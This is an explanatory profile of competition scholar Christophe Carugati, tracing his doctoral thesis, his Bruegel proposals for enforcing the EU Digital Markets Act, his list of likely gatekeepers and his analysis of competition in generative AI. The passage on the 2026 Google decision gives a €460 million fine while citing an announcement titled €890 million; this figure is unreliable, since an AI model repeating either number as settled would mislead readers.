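# Christophe Carugati: career and work on competition in digital markets

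## Who is Christophe Carugati, and how did he come to study competition in digital markets?

Christophe Carugati is a scholar of competition law and economics who works on digital markets. He founded Digital Competition, which CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes as a research and advisory firm based in Brussels. He completed a doctorate at Paris II University in 2020 and was an affiliate fellow at Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, until December 2023. Most of his publications are about enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Union's 2022 regulation of large platforms, or competition in generative AI. In August 2025 he released his first Digital Competition Outlook, a 12-page report on the year ahead in Europe and the United Kingdom. According to PPC Land's *Digital competition expert outlines four key priority areas for 2025-2026* (2025), the report's priorities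 are AI, digital competition regimes, digital mergers and competitiveness.

### Competition law and the Digital Markets Act

Competition law prohibits the abuse of a dominant position and agreements that restrict competition, such as price-fixing cartels. It also lets authorities block harmful mergers. Authorities apply these rules mostly case by case. To prove an abuse, an authority first defines the relevant market, meaning the set of products that customers treat as substitutes. It must then show that the firm is dominant in that market and that specific conduct was abusive, and the firm can contest each step in court. The process takes a long time. The European Commission began investigating Google's treatment of its own shopping service in 2010, fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024.

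The steps were already slow, and digital platforms made them harder. The textbook way to define a market is to ask whether a firm that controlled a product could profitably raise its price by 5 or 10 percent. A free search engine or social network has no such price to raise. Its users provide data and attention instead, so if the firm abuses its position, they may end up with weaker privacy rather than a higher bill. Platforms also tend to become more useful as more people join them, so a rival that loses its users during a ten-year case may not survive to benefit from the judgment.

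Mergers raise a related difficulty, because authorities usually decide which deals to review by turnover, and a young company with millions of users may have hardly any. Pérez de Lamo (2019), in *Preserving Innovation Competition in the Digital Era*, describes the worry about "killer acquisitions", in which an incumbent buys a promising company to remove a future competitor.

The DMA is the EU's attempt to avoid the slowness of individual cases. IUS Giuffrè's *The Digital Markets Act* (2022), a legal commentary, says the act differs from competition law mainly in that it works by prohibition, has a closed list of duties, and regulates one sector in advance. The Commission need not define a market or prove harm before a duty applies. For instance, the owner of a search engine covered by the act may not rank its own services above those of rivals, even if doing so would not have harmed competition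 in that case. This approach is quicker, but it leaves a firm less room to show that a practice was good for its users.

The duties bind only gatekeepers, the firms that the Commission has designated under the act. Bruegel's *Insights for successful enforcement of Europe's Digital Markets Act* (2022), which Carugati wrote with Catarina Martins, describes them as platforms that businesses and consumers find hard to avoid. A gatekeeper must provide at least one of ten types of core platform service, which include search engines, social networks, operating systems, web browsers, cloud computing and online advertising. The Commission presumes that a firm qualifies if it passes certain size thresholds. The firm needs annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion. The service in question also needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000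 yearly business users in the EU. A firm above the thresholds can still try to rebut the presumption.

Parliament and the member states agreed on the Digital Markets Act in principle in March 2022. It entered into force on 1 November 2022 and applied from May 2023, with the Commission as its sole enforcer, as Bruegel's *With a little help from some friends* (2022) sets out. Gatekeepers must explain to the Commission how they intend to comply. *How to Implement the DMA?* (2023), the programme of a conference at CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, treats this as a new role for the enforcer. In September 2023 the Commission designated the first six gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

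### From Toulouse to Paris II

Bruegel's profile page, *Christophe Carugati*, lists a double bachelor's degree in law and economics from the Toulouse School of Economics and a master's in business law from Aix-Marseille University. He then took the European Master in Law and Economics at Bologna, Hamburg and Vienna. He also gained some experience of competition practice as an intern in Paris law firms. The profile gives no years for the degrees or internships. By 2018 he was a doctoral researcher at Paris II's centre for law and economics, writing on big data and competition law.

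*The 2017 Facebook Saga* (Carugati, 2018), a seven-page article in the *European Competition and Regulatory Law Review*, shows his interest in platforms. It covers the aftermath of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. During the merger review in 2014, Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably match accounts across the two services. WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it would share user data with Facebook, and in 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it. Consumer and data protection authorities in several countries opened their own investigations into the data transfer. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, reached the preliminary view that Facebook had abused its dominant position by breaching data protection rules.

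Several kinds of regulator were looking at much the same conduct under different laws. Carugati concluded that authorities should consider privacy in any data-driven merger or antitrust case, and that competition, consumer and data protection agencies must work together.

Both conclusions were contentious at the time. The Bundeskartellamt prohibited Facebook's data collection policy on 6 February 2019, and the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court and the Federal Court of Justice then issued conflicting rulings on whether it could. Witt (2020), in *Excessive Data Collection as Anticompetitive Conduct*, takes this conflict as a sign of how deeply the question divided competition specialists. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority may find a breach of data protection law while examining an abuse of dominance, provided it cooperates with the data protection authorities.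 The ruling is very close to Carugati's 2018 position on cooperation but more modest on privacy, since it permits authorities to consider data protection where a case calls for it and does not require them to do so every time.

### The 2020 thesis

Carugati's doctoral thesis, *Competition law and economics of big data: a new competition rulebook* (2020), has three chapters. According to its abstract, the argument begins with repairs to competition law and ends with a proposal to regulate the digital economy.

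In the opening chapter, Carugati proposes new economic tools for defining the relevant market and a set of factors for assessing market power in what he calls the data-driven economy. He was addressing the difficulty of analysing services that have no price. One remedy economists discussed in those years was to replace the hypothetical price rise used to define markets with a hypothetical fall in quality, and to ask whether enough users would leave if a social network collected somewhat more of their data or showed them more advertisements. But quality has no natural unit, so "five percent less privacy" has no definite meaning, and some users would hardly notice the change. Market power is hard to assess for similar reasons. A share of sales is a poor measure of it when the service is free, so an authority has to look at things like access to data and the difficulty of switching.

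In February 2024 the Commission replaced its guidance on market definition for the first time since 1997, and the new text covers zero-price products and competition on quality. The change supports Carugati's case for reform more than any particular tool he proposed, because many economists and lawyers had called for the same thing by then.

In the second chapter, on mergers and anticompetitive practices, he discusses privacy, algorithmic cartels and pre-emptive mergers. In an algorithmic cartel, pricing software coordinates the firms' prices. If competitors agree to use the same program to keep prices up, ordinary cartel law covers them. The case is harder when each firm's software learns independently that undercutting the others is unprofitable. Prices rise as they would in a cartel, but the law prohibits an agreement or some form of contact, and nobody has agreed to anything. Pre-emptive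 mergers are purchases that stop a possible rival before it becomes a real one, a concern that Pérez de Lamo discusses as killer acquisitions. The difficulty is mostly one of evidence, because the authority must judge what a small company would have become if nobody had bought it.

Carugati's boldest claim in the chapter is that authorities should integrate privacy into all data-related merger and antitrust cases, because data necessarily involve privacy and data protection. The claim is too broad. If two companies merge their records of wind turbine performance, the merger may well raise a competition problem about data, but it raises almost no privacy problem. The argument is much stronger for personal data, which most of the famous platform cases are about.

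Even in that narrower form it has critics, who warn that merging the two fields could make enforcement incoherent, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre. People differ in how much they value privacy, and they often say they care about it but give their data away for very little, which researchers call the privacy paradox. If an authority cannot tell how much users mind a loss of privacy, it will struggle to treat that loss as a fall in quality. ICLE adds that authorities that treat privacy breaches as competitive harms may become general-purpose enforcers.

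In *The Antitrust Privacy Dilemma* (2021), Carugati observes that antitrust cases about privacy come in two opposite kinds. He published a later version of the paper in the *European Competition Journal* in 2023. In some cases, the alleged abuse reduces users' privacy, as in the German case against Facebook. In others, it increases privacy, as with Apple's rule that apps must ask permission before they track a user. That rule protects users but also hurts advertising firms that compete with Apple. An authority would be inclined to clear Apple if it simply counted privacy as a good, and to strike the rule down if it ignored privacy.

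*The antitrust privacy dilemma* (Carugati, 2023) proposes a framework for telling these cases apart and a procedure for designing remedies. Competition authorities, other regulators and the affected firms would jointly work out a remedy that goes no further than necessary, so that the benefits for privacy survive. This position is more careful than the one in his thesis, since it allows that privacy can serve as a cover for exclusion. France's competition authority later reasoned in a similar way when it fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It accepted the aim of Apple's tracking rule but objected to the way Apple had implemented it. Under Carugati's procedure, somebody would still have to decide, when the regulators disagree, how much competition a given gain in privacy is worth.

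The third chapter contains the case for regulation. Carugati argues that the digital economy is highly concentrated and that markets cannot correct their failures by themselves. He then analyses five expert reports and considers other proposals. All five appeared in 2019, a year in which, as the introduction to Padilla and Crémer (2020), *How to make competition policy fit for the digital age?* recalls, antitrust authorities around the world adopted or commissioned many such studies:

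- The Furman report, for the British government, recommended a digital markets unit and a code of conduct for the most powerful platforms.
- The Crémer report, for the European Commission, held that the existing framework of competition law was flexible enough, and suggested changes in how authorities apply it, including who bears the burden of proof.
- The Schallbruch report, from a German government commission, called for an EU regulation with rules of conduct for dominant platforms.
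- The ACCC report, from Australia's competition authority, proposed a specialist branch for platforms and changes to merger law.
- The Stigler report, from a committee at the University of Chicago, proposed a digital authority for the United States. The thesis abstract groups it with the government-commissioned reports, but it was an academic initiative.

These reports agreed on much of the economics, including how data, scale and network effects favour the leading firm, but they did not all conclude that regulation was needed. The Crémer report is the important exception, because it accepted most of the diagnosis but still preferred to work through competition law. Concentration justifies regulation only if authorities cannot fix the problem with their existing powers.

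*Evaluating the Case for Regulation of Digital Platforms*, a review of the same wave of reports, disputes that premise. It finds that the revival of regulation probably rests on an alleged gap in antitrust rules and their enforcement, not on a real market failure. Concentration alone does not prove failure, since a firm may be large because people prefer its product. But the distinction matters less in practice if entry is difficult and a case takes fourteen years from opening to final judgment, because weak enforcement is then one reason the market stays as it is. The thesis seems to have the stronger argument on this point, though the point supports faster procedures about as well as it supports a list of fixed prohibitions.

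EU legislators chose the list for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the Commission proposed in December 2020, the year of Carugati's thesis. He had just spent several years studying whether to regulate platforms, and now he had a draft law to work on.

### The Center for Data Innovation and Bruegel

By February 2021 Carugati was working on European data policy as a senior policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank that is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. ITIF's profile page, *Christophe Carugati*, lists two submissions to the European Commission from that month. One, dated 4 February, welcomed plans for a European health data space, on the ground that easier data exchange would help AI applications in health care and let firms operate at a larger scale.

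The other, of 8 February, was feedback on the proposed Data Governance Act. According to Competition Policy International (2022), the law was meant to make a single European market for data possible, notably by building trust in its main participants. The feedback was that the proposal was a positive step but needed clarification on three points. Data protection and competition laws should not prevent firms from sharing data, trade with countries outside the EU needed safeguards, and public bodies should not charge excessive fees for access. In his thesis, Carugati wanted authorities to bring more privacy analysis into competition cases, whereas the concern here was that data protection and competition laws might hinder useful data sharing. The two positions are compatible, and a submission for an employer is weaker evidence of his own views than his doctoral thesis.

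He moved to Bruegel around the turn of 2022. The last event on ITIF's page is dated 16 November 2021, and in early December he was still publishing under his Paris II affiliation. Bruegel's page for the panel *Who will enforce the Digital Markets Act?*, held about a year after the Commission proposed the act, already lists him as an affiliate fellow. He appeared on the panel with Cani Fernández, the president of Spain's competition authority, and the competition lawyer Assimakis Komninos.

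Affiliate fellow is a junior title at Bruegel. The think tank's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) describes affiliate fellows as typically younger scholars still working on doctorates or in post-doctoral research, whereas research fellows have several years of professional experience and senior fellows are established figures. Carugati already had his doctorate. Bruegel's members, which include governments and international corporations, help design its research programme. Once the board has settled the topics, however, the researchers work independently and Bruegel takes no institutional standpoint, so Carugati's papers there represent his own views.

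While at Bruegel he also taught a competition law seminar to master's students at Lille University, a post he has since left. His first blog posts for the think tank, in May and June 2022, were about how the Commission should organise itself to enforce the DMA and how national regulators with overlapping powers should share information and cases. He kept writing about enforcement for most of the next two years, and in 2023 he also began writing about generative AI.

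## What did he argue at Bruegel about enforcing the Digital Markets Act?

Carugati began writing about the Digital Markets Act (DMA) for Bruegel in May 2022, when the EU had settled what large platforms must and must not do, but not how the Commission would enforce those rules. The rules are short. For example, the ban on self-preferencing, which stops a platform from ranking its own products more favourably than those of rivals, is two sentences long and does not define equal treatment. Platforms would propose how to comply, and a small team of officials would have to judge whether the proposals were good enough.

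### Staff and overlapping cases

The DMA began in DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, but its rules draw on competition cases handled by another department, DG COMP. In their May 2022 post for Bruegel, Carugati and Catarina Martins proposed that DG CONNECT monitor the platforms and DG COMP enforce the rules. They gave priority to the enforcement team because rules have no effect unless someone enforces them.

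They also calculated how many employees the Commission would have per rule per firm. The Commission planned to assign 80 people to enforcement, while Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, wanted 220. With 21 rules and 14 expected gatekeepers, that would mean 0.3 or 0.7 employees per rule per firm. Having two would require 605 people and cost €613 million, about 0.04 percent of the firms' worldwide turnover. The calculation is rough, because not every rule applies to every firm, and it overstated the shortage, because the Commission designated only six firms in 2023. With six firms and the 22 rules of the final text, 80 people would mean 0.6 per rule per firm. The point about skills is stronger. Among the officials whose background they could trace, 68 percent had trained in law and only 5 percent in informatics, although enforcement requires examining the platforms'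 algorithms.

In Bruegel's *How the European Union can best apply the Digital Markets Act*, from October 2022, Carugati recommended closing investigations that overlapped with the DMA in return for binding commitments from the firms to follow it, since competition cases drew on the same officials. He counted at least 51 cases that European authorities had opened against likely gatekeepers. Of the 29 still running, 23 fell into areas that the DMA covers. For new conduct, he argued that the Commission should try the DMA first because it was quicker. The Commission closed two Amazon investigations with commitments that December, but France's authority pursued its case against Apple's tracking rule until it imposed the 2025 fine.

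### Cooperation between regulators

Some conduct falls under several laws at once. WhatsApp's sharing of user data with Facebook, the subject of Carugati's 2018 article, is an example. Italy's competition authority treated it as a breach of consumer law, and Hamburg's data protection authority found that a similar practice broke data protection law. Authorities in Turkey, India, Brazil and Argentina were investigating it under competition law. In Bruegel's *A practical arrangement for cooperation between digital economy regulators* (2022), Carugati proposed a procedure for such cases in three parts:

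- **Case information:** A national regulator that opens a case involving several fields of law or several countries informs the Commission. The Commission publishes a summary in a database that alerts the other regulators concerned.
- **Case allocation:** One authority takes the lead. The choice depends on what the main harm is, how strongly each law would deter the firm, how much the authority would have to prove, and where its decision would apply.
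- **Case resolution:** The lead authority works with a joint team from the other regulators, and together they design one remedy for all the legal problems.

He applied the allocation criteria to Apple's tracking rule, which France, Germany and Poland were investigating separately. He concluded that the Commission should have taken the case under competition law, because the alleged harm was to Apple's competitors, competition law allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and a Commission decision would apply across the EU. But competition law's high standard of proof counts against using it, and he did not explain how to weigh one criterion against another. This omission makes little difference for Apple, where most of the criteria support the same choice, but it would matter a good deal for WhatsApp, where each regulator saw a different main harm.

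Carugati pointed out in a November 2022 post for Bruegel that national authorities had little reason to help enforce the DMA, since they would use their own staff on cases that the Commission would decide. He suggested joint investigations in which the Commission would publicly credit its partners. He also wanted the Commission to be able to delegate cases that resemble DMA cases to national authorities, which would decide them under national or EU competition law. Wolters Kluwer's *Harmonised in Theory, Fragmented in Practice?* presents the opposing view, that national enforcement of DMA-like rules is costly and fragments the EU market. Carugati had seen the risk of fragmentation and wanted the Commission to supervise, but supervision would not make the national laws the same.

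The matter is still unsettled. In *Towards a Digital Clearinghouse 2.0* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor suggested that legislators might eventually create an independent central body to keep the regulators consistent. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) presents a European system of digital regulators only as a policy option.

### Which firms would be gatekeepers?

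In Bruegel's *Which mergers should the European Commission review under the Digital Markets Act?* (2022), Carugati listed 13 likely gatekeepers. A list from May had 14, including Verizon because of Yahoo. He checked whether each firm had enough turnover or market value and whether it offered a core platform service. He could not check the user thresholds, because the data were not public.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Firms |
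|---|---|
| On the list, designated in September 2023 | Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft |
| On the list, designated later | Booking |
| On the list, not designated | Airbnb, Oracle, PayPal, Salesforce, SAP, Uber, Zoom |
| Not on the list, designated in September 2023 | ByteDance |

The list included five of the first six gatekeepers, and six of the seven that the Rome think tank IAI counted in April 2026. It also named seven firms that the Commission has not designated. The lack of user data probably explains several of these. Oracle, Salesforce and SAP sell mainly to businesses and would struggle to reach 45 million monthly users. Airbnb, Uber and Zoom qualified only on their market value in 2021, when technology shares were high, and Zoom exceeded the €75 billion threshold by only €0.4 billion. Booking was on the list but not among the first six gatekeepers. It said that the pandemic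 had kept it below the thresholds but that it expected to pass them by the end of 2023, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Into the Final Stretch* (2023). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is not publicly traded, which may be why Carugati's search of financial data missed it.

He returned to the method in Bruegel's *The difficulty of designating gatekeepers under the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023). He recommended using a firm's median market value over the year instead of the average, so that a brief peak would count for less. He also proposed treating two services of one firm as separate if they perform different tasks or if people can use each without the other. Facebook and Messenger meet this test. Google Maps is a harder case because it appears inside Google Search but also works alone, and he thought it might well be separate. The Commission later designated all four services separately.

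The list's main purpose, however, was to study mergers. Likely gatekeepers had bought 1,149 companies between 1987 and July 2022, and the Commission had reviewed only 21 of these deals, mostly because the acquired companies had too little turnover. Under the DMA, gatekeepers must report their planned digital acquisitions, and member states could then refer suspicious ones to the Commission. Carugati wanted member states to refer a deal if the two firms' users overlapped, if the target led an important future market, or if it offered a core platform service.

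He preferred these criteria to the theory of killer acquisitions because a buyer's intentions are hard to prove. Meta bought the messaging service Beluga in 2011 and closed it within the year, and an outsider cannot tell whether it was removing a competitor or absorbing a product. It is easier to check whether the companies' users overlap. But deciding which future market is important takes much the same guesswork he was trying to avoid. The referral route narrowed in September 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission may not accept a referral from a country that has no power to review the deal under its own law.

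### The self-preferencing ban and a search engine's shopping service

In Bruegel's *How to implement the self-preferencing ban* (2022), Carugati used the Commission's 2017 Google Shopping decision to work out what the DMA would require. The Commission had found, roughly, that when someone searched for a product such as running shoes, Google showed its own price comparison service in a box at the top of the page, with pictures and prices, while rival services appeared much further down as plain links.

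Users may well like the box, but that is not a defence under the DMA. The Commission only has to find that the search engine favours its own service in ranking, or in crawling and indexing (finding and storing pages before ranking them). An official who mistakes fair treatment for favouritism may therefore ban something useful, and there is no later stage at which to correct the error.

Carugati argued that the ranking criteria must be objective and unbiased. The search engine can put its own shopping service first because the service has the most traffic, but not because the search engine owns it. However, a platform can choose an objective criterion because it expects to win on it. His example is Amazon ranking products by price, knowing that its size lets it charge less than other sellers. An outsider cannot distinguish this from ranking by price because shoppers want low prices. The same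 reasoning undermines his traffic example, since a shopping service that has spent years at the top of the results page probably owes much of its traffic to that position.

Unequal treatment can also be hard to detect. The box is visible to anyone, but Google's algorithms also pushed rival services down the page while exempting its own, and an authority can't establish that without access to the algorithms. The authority must also decide which services count as rivals. Carugati searched Google for the film *Top Gun: Maverick* and found Google's film store listed above Apple's, with Google's offering the lower price. Google may have treated its rivals equally if they are other film stores, but may not have if they are comparison sites such as JustWatch, which were not in the box.

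On his account, the owner of the search engine would have to do the following to comply:

- Explain in plain language which criteria determine the ranking and why they are objective and unbiased.
- Support the explanation with independent tests that remove a suspect criterion, such as price or ownership.
- Put rival comparison services through the same algorithm and give them the same display and positioning, or explain why a difference is necessary.

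Google would not have to remove the box. Some of its rivals had asked for that, but Carugati objected that removing it would make search worse for users. He wanted the Commission to issue guidance on what "more favourably" and "rivals" mean, and to appoint outside auditors and replace them regularly so that they did not grow too close to the firm.

Peitz (2023) likewise thought that the Commission must judge what self-preferencing covers, and warned that imposing a particular design on a platform might not serve consumers. But Franck and Hartl (2025), in *Coping with Undesirable Effects of DMA Implementation*, observe that the act allows some short-term harm to users. If so, a loss of quality alone does not rule out a remedy, and Carugati's defence of the box needs more support than he gave it.

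The Commission opened an investigation of Google in 2024 and fined it €460 million for self-preferencing on 23 July 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that the decision runs to 153 pages and covers nine services, from shopping units to a solitaire game. The time and detail involved support Carugati's warning that the ban would not enforce itself. He had also doubted that the Commission had the staff to tailor the ban to each practice, but the decision suggests that it can at least examine services one by one.

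### Dialogue with the platforms

In May 2022, Carugati and Martins preferred written guidance to talks with individual gatekeepers, because talks are slow and give the firm a chance to influence officials. By early 2023 the Commission was already holding talks and public workshops, and Carugati proposed rules for them in Bruegel's *A model for a participative approach to digital competition regulation* (2023). The regulated firm and other interested parties, often its competitors, would have equal speaking time and would have to offer concrete solutions with evidence. The regulator would publish a reasoned decision on the proposals, with guidance where needed, and the firm would then design its compliance measures accordingly.

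To choose between proposals, the regulator would ask what outcome the rule is meant to achieve, whether a less restrictive measure would achieve it, and whether the costs are proportionate. Carugati applied this test to a Dutch case from December 2021, in which the competition authority ordered Apple to let dating apps use other payment systems. Apple had been taking a 30 percent commission, and it now charged 27 percent to apps that used another system. On a €10 purchase, a developer that switched would save money only if the new payment provider charged less than 30 cents. Carugati reported that no Dutch dating app had switched. He accepted that Apple might need some commission to fund the app store, but he argued that the 27 percent rate failed the test because no rational developer would take the offer.

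This is hard to reconcile with his view, elsewhere in the same paper, that the 27 percent fee would probably comply with the DMA. The act requires "effective" compliance, and lawyers and economists disagreed about what that meant. By Carugati's account, academics including Alexandre de Streel and Eugene Kimmelman argued in *Enforcing the Digital Markets Act* that gatekeepers should show results, such as users switching to another provider. Carugati replied that people may stay because they prefer the gatekeeper's service. He added that the act does not let a firm excuse a practice by its good effects, so it would be inconsistent to demand proof of good effects. Yet his cost test rejects Apple's fee on the prediction that nobody will use the alternative, which comes close to judging effects in advance. The test is still sensible because it measures whether the firm has offered a worthwhile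 choice, rather than how many people take it.

In *The Digital Markets Act is about enabling rights*, Carugati (2023) argued that a gatekeeper complies if it properly opens its operating system to other app stores, even if nobody builds one. He said the gatekeeper should show, with surveys and tests for example, that users know their rights and can exercise them without manipulation. In Bruegel's *Compliance principles for the Digital Markets Act* (2023), he grouped the duties under access, fair conditions, information, choice and flexibility (easy switching).

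Carugati acknowledged the main objection to dialogue, that platforms can use it to delay or shape their duties, and warned of endless discussions or a poor solution after heavy lobbying. To prevent this, he relied mostly on openness. The Commission would publish who attended closed meetings, summary minutes and the non-confidential documents, and outside experts could check what the firms submitted. He also argued that talks without competitors would be worse, since the regulator would hear only the platform's side. If a firm refused to cooperate, the Commission could still use its formal powers, including fines.

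He admitted that this would not stop officials from leaving for jobs in industry, and that dialogue might help a firm overwhelm the regulator with documents. To address those problems, he suggested better funding, competitive pay and more expert staff.

These answers deal better with lobbying than with delay. His rules set no deadlines, and his claim that dialogue saves time rests on a comparison with antitrust cases that last years. The Commission has relied heavily on persuasion, and it did not fine Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million until 2025. Even after those fines, Bruegel's *How does current DMA enforcement affect digital market competition?* asked how much longer developers would have to wait to launch working app stores, wallets and accessories.

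## What did he argue about competition in generative AI, and how has it held up?

Carugati began writing about generative AI in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His first piece, *Search to answer engine shift challenges dynamic competition* (2023), was about answer engines, services that reply to a query with generated text instead of a list of links. Three Bruegel working papers followed that year. In all of them he found the market competitive but warned that companies with a strong position in search, software or cloud computing might use that position to get ahead in AI.

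### Were entry barriers low?

In *Competition in generative artificial intelligence foundation models* (2023), the broadest of the papers, Carugati examined the market for foundation models. These are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can use to build many applications. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 powered both ChatGPT and Microsoft's answer engine.

According to Carugati, a developer needs three inputs: a language model, data and computing power. He also uses "language model" to mean a foundation model, so the list makes sense for a developer who adapts somebody else's model. Much of his argument is about that kind of developer.

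He thought the barriers to obtaining these inputs were low or surmountable. He listed ten notable models from ten developers. Outsiders could download and modify the five open models but could only pay to use the five closed ones. About 37,000 open datasets were available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Only a few companies, including Google and Microsoft, could supply up-to-date data from the whole web, but many applications do not need it.

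Computing power was the hardest case for him, as his own figures show:

| Market | Shares of the largest suppliers |
|---|---|
| Graphics processors, 2022 | Nvidia 82%, AMD 9%, Intel 9% |
| Central processors, 2022 | Intel 68.7%, AMD 31.3% |
| Cloud computing, early 2023 | Amazon 32–34%, Microsoft 23%, Google 10% |

Large models need graphics processors because these chips perform many calculations at once. The supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI had 10,000 of them. Carugati accepted that it is very hard to start making such chips, but a model developer can rent them from a cloud company. The three largest cloud companies together had about 65 percent of the world market. He still considered the cloud market competitive because it was growing by 20 percent a year and both large and small providers were releasing new services for AI.

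The Nvidia figure covers all separate graphics cards, including those in gaming computers, so it is less useful than it looks. In *The competitive relationship between cloud computing and generative AI* (2023), Carugati gave 88 percent for the same year, citing the same website, and presented it as a share of AI chips without explaining the difference.

His best evidence that entry was cheap was Koala, a chatbot that Berkeley researchers trained in six hours for less than $100 and released in April 2023. Carugati reported that it performed about as well as closed models trained on far more data. He concluded that good data could make up for having less of it, and that developers might not need to build a large model.

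But the $100 covered only the last step. The researchers started from LLaMA, which Meta had already trained at its own expense, and adjusted it with dialogue data that included conversations with ChatGPT. Koala shows that adapting a model is cheap, but it is little evidence of what making one costs. Carugati's table also lists LLaMA as available for non-commercial use only, so a company could not have built a business on Koala. Meta removed most of that legal obstacle in July 2023 by allowing commercial use of the next version, Llama 2, but entrants still depended on Meta's willingness to keep publishing its models.

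Carugati wrote that barriers to entry could be relatively low unless a developer wanted to create a large model on its own hardware. That exception covers most of the companies competing to make the best models. In *Antitrust issues raised by answer engines* (2023), he had called entry costly and noted that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023. By 2025, the large technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI, according to Goehsl (2026) in *What if disruption really happens*.

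### Would a few firms win?

Economists disagree about what such costs do to competition. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can, because training costs the same however many people use the model. If training costs $1 billion, a firm with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover the money, while a firm with 10 million needs $100. The larger firm can charge less, attract more customers and spend more on its next model. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition only among models behind the frontier, a group that includes Koala.

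The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, also describes the inputs as scarce in its 2024 submission to the Commission, *Competition in Generative AI*. It says a competitive model requires limited and expensive chips, cloud capacity, vast amounts of good data and sought-after skills.

Other studies came closer to Carugati's view. Głowicka and Málek, in *Digital Empires Reinforced?*, counted 11 start-ups that had raised at least $100 million by February 2024, and reported that several models performed about equally well. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), by Zach Meyers and Marc Bourreau, considers sustained and intense competition possible. One reason it gives, which counters the natural monopoly argument, is that up-front costs are falling and running costs are rising. If training cost only $100 million but each customer cost $200 to serve, the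 larger firm in the example would need $201 per customer to cover its costs and the smaller one $210, a difference the smaller firm could survive.

CERRE is more cautious about data and identifies a user's history with a service as a possible chokepoint. Someone whose assistant has stored two years of their requests loses the benefit of that history by switching to a rival, even if the rival's model is just as good.

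In early 2024 Carugati wrote that there was no substantive evidence that a few large platforms controlled the supply of models. He pointed to the 477,000 open models on Hugging Face. That count is a poor measure of competition, because many of the models are variants of the same few and may have hardly any users.

### The harms he expected

Carugati expected most of the trouble to come from leveraging, the use of a dominant position in one market to gain ground in another. Carugati gave three hypothetical examples:

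- A search company places its own answer engine above those of rivals, as Google had done with its shopping service.
- The owner of an operating system preinstalls its own AI applications, as Microsoft had done with Windows Media Player until the Commission ruled against it in 2004.
- The owner of a dominant program requires outside developers to use its model when they build AI features for that program.

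He also considered what would happen if a developer cut off competitors' access to its model. They could usually switch to another model. But if Microsoft accepted only GPT in applications for Office, a company that lost access to GPT would have no substitute.

Another concern was scraping, the large-scale collection of data from websites. An answer engine that draws on a travel site's reviews to recommend hotels competes with that site for readers. If readers stop clicking through, the site loses advertising income and has less reason to publish reviews. US officials had raised a similar concern about Google, which agreed in 2013 to let specialised sites opt out of such copying for five years. In his paper on answer engines, Carugati cited research from 2020 in which direct answers on a results page reduced clicks on the links below, but nobody yet knew how people would treat links inside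 a generated answer. He wanted authorities to study this question first, and to work on payment for publishers only if the links did not send readers back to the publishers' sites.

He was least certain about collusion. Two British sellers of posters had used pricing software to carry out a price-fixing agreement, and companies could use a language model in the same way. His thesis had discussed a harder case, in which software learns to coordinate prices by itself, but he knew of no economic studies on whether language models could do this.

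In cloud computing, Carugati saw a danger that customers would find it hard to leave. Providers attract them with free credits and may then charge them to move their data out, or make their own systems hard to connect to a rival's. The problem grows if one company sells the AI model, the cloud service and the office software together. He did not think authorities should condemn such packages outright, since products from one company may also work better together.

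### Microsoft's search index and the refusal-to-supply test

In March 2023 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had threatened to restrict access to its web index for search engines that used it to build their own answer engines. An index is a stored and organised record of what is on the web. According to Carugati, only Google and Microsoft bore the cost of building one, and several smaller search engines relied on theirs. Microsoft said its terms of use prohibited rivals from using its index in this way.

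EU law rarely forces a dominant firm to supply its competitors. Carugati worked through the conditions that the EU's Court of Justice set in its *Bronner* (1998) and *IMS Health* (2004) judgments:

1. The input is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The cost of building an index helps the smaller search engines here.
2. The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition in another market. Carugati thought this unlikely, because Google and a small company called Neeva offered answer engines without relying on Microsoft's index.
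3. The firm has no objective justification. Microsoft could cite its terms of use, but he thought the terms might themselves be unfair, since Microsoft used the same index for its own answer engine.
4. If intellectual property protects the input, the refusal also prevents a new product that customers may want. The rivals would probably fail here, because Microsoft already had an answer engine.

All the test's conditions have to hold, so the rivals would probably lose. The test also applies only to a dominant firm, and Carugati did not show that Microsoft was dominant in supplying index data.

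He saw one possible way around the requirement of indispensability. In its 2021 *Slovak Telekom* judgment, the Court did not require an authority to prove indispensability when it was challenging unfair terms of access rather than an outright refusal. Microsoft was already supplying its index, so its restriction looked more like unfair terms. But Slovak Telekom, unlike Microsoft, had a regulatory duty to give access, and Carugati left open whether the ruling would apply to Microsoft. He thought the rivals would in any case struggle to show that all competition would disappear.

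Neeva closed in June 2023, the month the paper appeared, which left Google as his only named example. His conclusion probably still holds. The EU's General Court accepted in 2007, in an earlier Microsoft case, that eliminating all *effective* competition is enough, but Google is plainly an effective competitor. The result is uncomfortable, because two companies that own an index could each refuse every smaller rival and point to the other as proof that competition remains. A complaint about discrimination might do better, since Carugati noted that unequal treatment of customers can be an abuse even where a refusal to supply is not.

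### Restrictions on open models

Carugati counted on open models to keep entry cheap, so he was wary of restrictions on them. Anyone can modify an open model, including people who want to do harm with it, which gives governments a reason to impose limits. If the limits make open models too risky or expensive to release, application developers will have to use closed ones, whose owners will then face less competition. He wanted competition authorities to work with legislators as they wrote such rules.

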